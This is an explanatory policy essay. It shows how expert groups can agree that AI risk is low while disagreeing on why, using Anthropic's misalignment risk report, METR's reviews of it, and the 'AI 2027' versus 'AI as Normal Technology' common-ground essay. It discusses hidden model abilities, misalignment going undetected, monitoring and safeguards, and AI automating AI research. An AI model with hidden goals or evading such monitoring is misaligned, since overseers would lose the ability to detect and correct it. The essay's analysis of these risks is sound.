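Two groups can also agree on the size of a risk but disagree about why it is that size. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment, or unintended goals, in those models as low, up from "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The company bases these claims partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones.

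The model-testing group METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

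The reasons matter because AI models keep improving. Suppose two reviewers both put the risk from a model at 0.1 per cent, but reach that figure differently (these numbers are invented):

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that it is misaligned, if able | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards fail, if it is able and misaligned | 10% | 50% |
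| Risk (the three multiplied) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, Reviewer A's estimate rises to 0.2 per cent and Reviewer B's to 10 per cent. A joint statement that the current risk is low would be accurate, but the minister wouldn't know from it that such a model would raise Reviewer B's estimate a hundredfold.

Even a very short summary can include both agreement and disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, headed his discussion of METR's review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

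For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models in use in July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

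Readers can't check that second disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A panel mapping disputes like this will need access to such evidence and a way to describe the grounds for disagreement without publishing the company's secrets.

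### What opponents could sign

In April 2025 two groups published opposing accounts of the future. "AI 2027" described a world in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up dramatically. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that change would be gradual. That November, members of both groups listed eleven points on which they agreed in a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

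Two of these points concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until someone built such a system, and that the world would not be normal if it arrived within ten years. Neither side had to change its forecast to sign this. It is conditional advice of the kind Andy Stirling recommends, and the essay sets out the remaining differences beside the agreements:

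| Question | Authors of "AI 2027" | Authors of "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will still do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up rapidly | Other limits, such as the need for real-world data, could hold it back |
| What do high scores on AI tests show? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating research | Little about whether AI can do the job itself |
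| Can other controls make up for poor alignment? | Only in weaker systems | They will help to manage the effects of AI |

The policies they agreed on would mostly impose little burden. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the models, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for companies secretly making very fast progress. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI systems should not control nuclear weapons or other critical systems on their own. They did not endorse any limits on building more powerful AI. Such limits would be far more burdensome, and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose them.

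A minister should take this agreement more seriously than the same list from five allies, because each side had reason to refuse if it thought the other was wrong. But the participants were volunteers who wanted to find common ground. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. They had not adopted a compromise between their two views, either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain why a "middle ground" is hard to find, and say that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

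The essay is weakest on the evidence that would decide between the two sides. At a workshop in July 2025, three of the authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. If both sides expect the same next few years, events in those years can't settle which side is right. The authors promised to develop measures that would distinguish their two futures early, but the essay doesn't contain any.

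One of their shared predictions, that AI systems in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, has already failed. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. "AI 2027" had probably considered such early progress more likely than Narayanan and Kapoor did, in which case it is evidence for the "AI 2027" side. But the essay gives one joint prediction without anyone's probability, so a reader can't work out how strong that evidence is.
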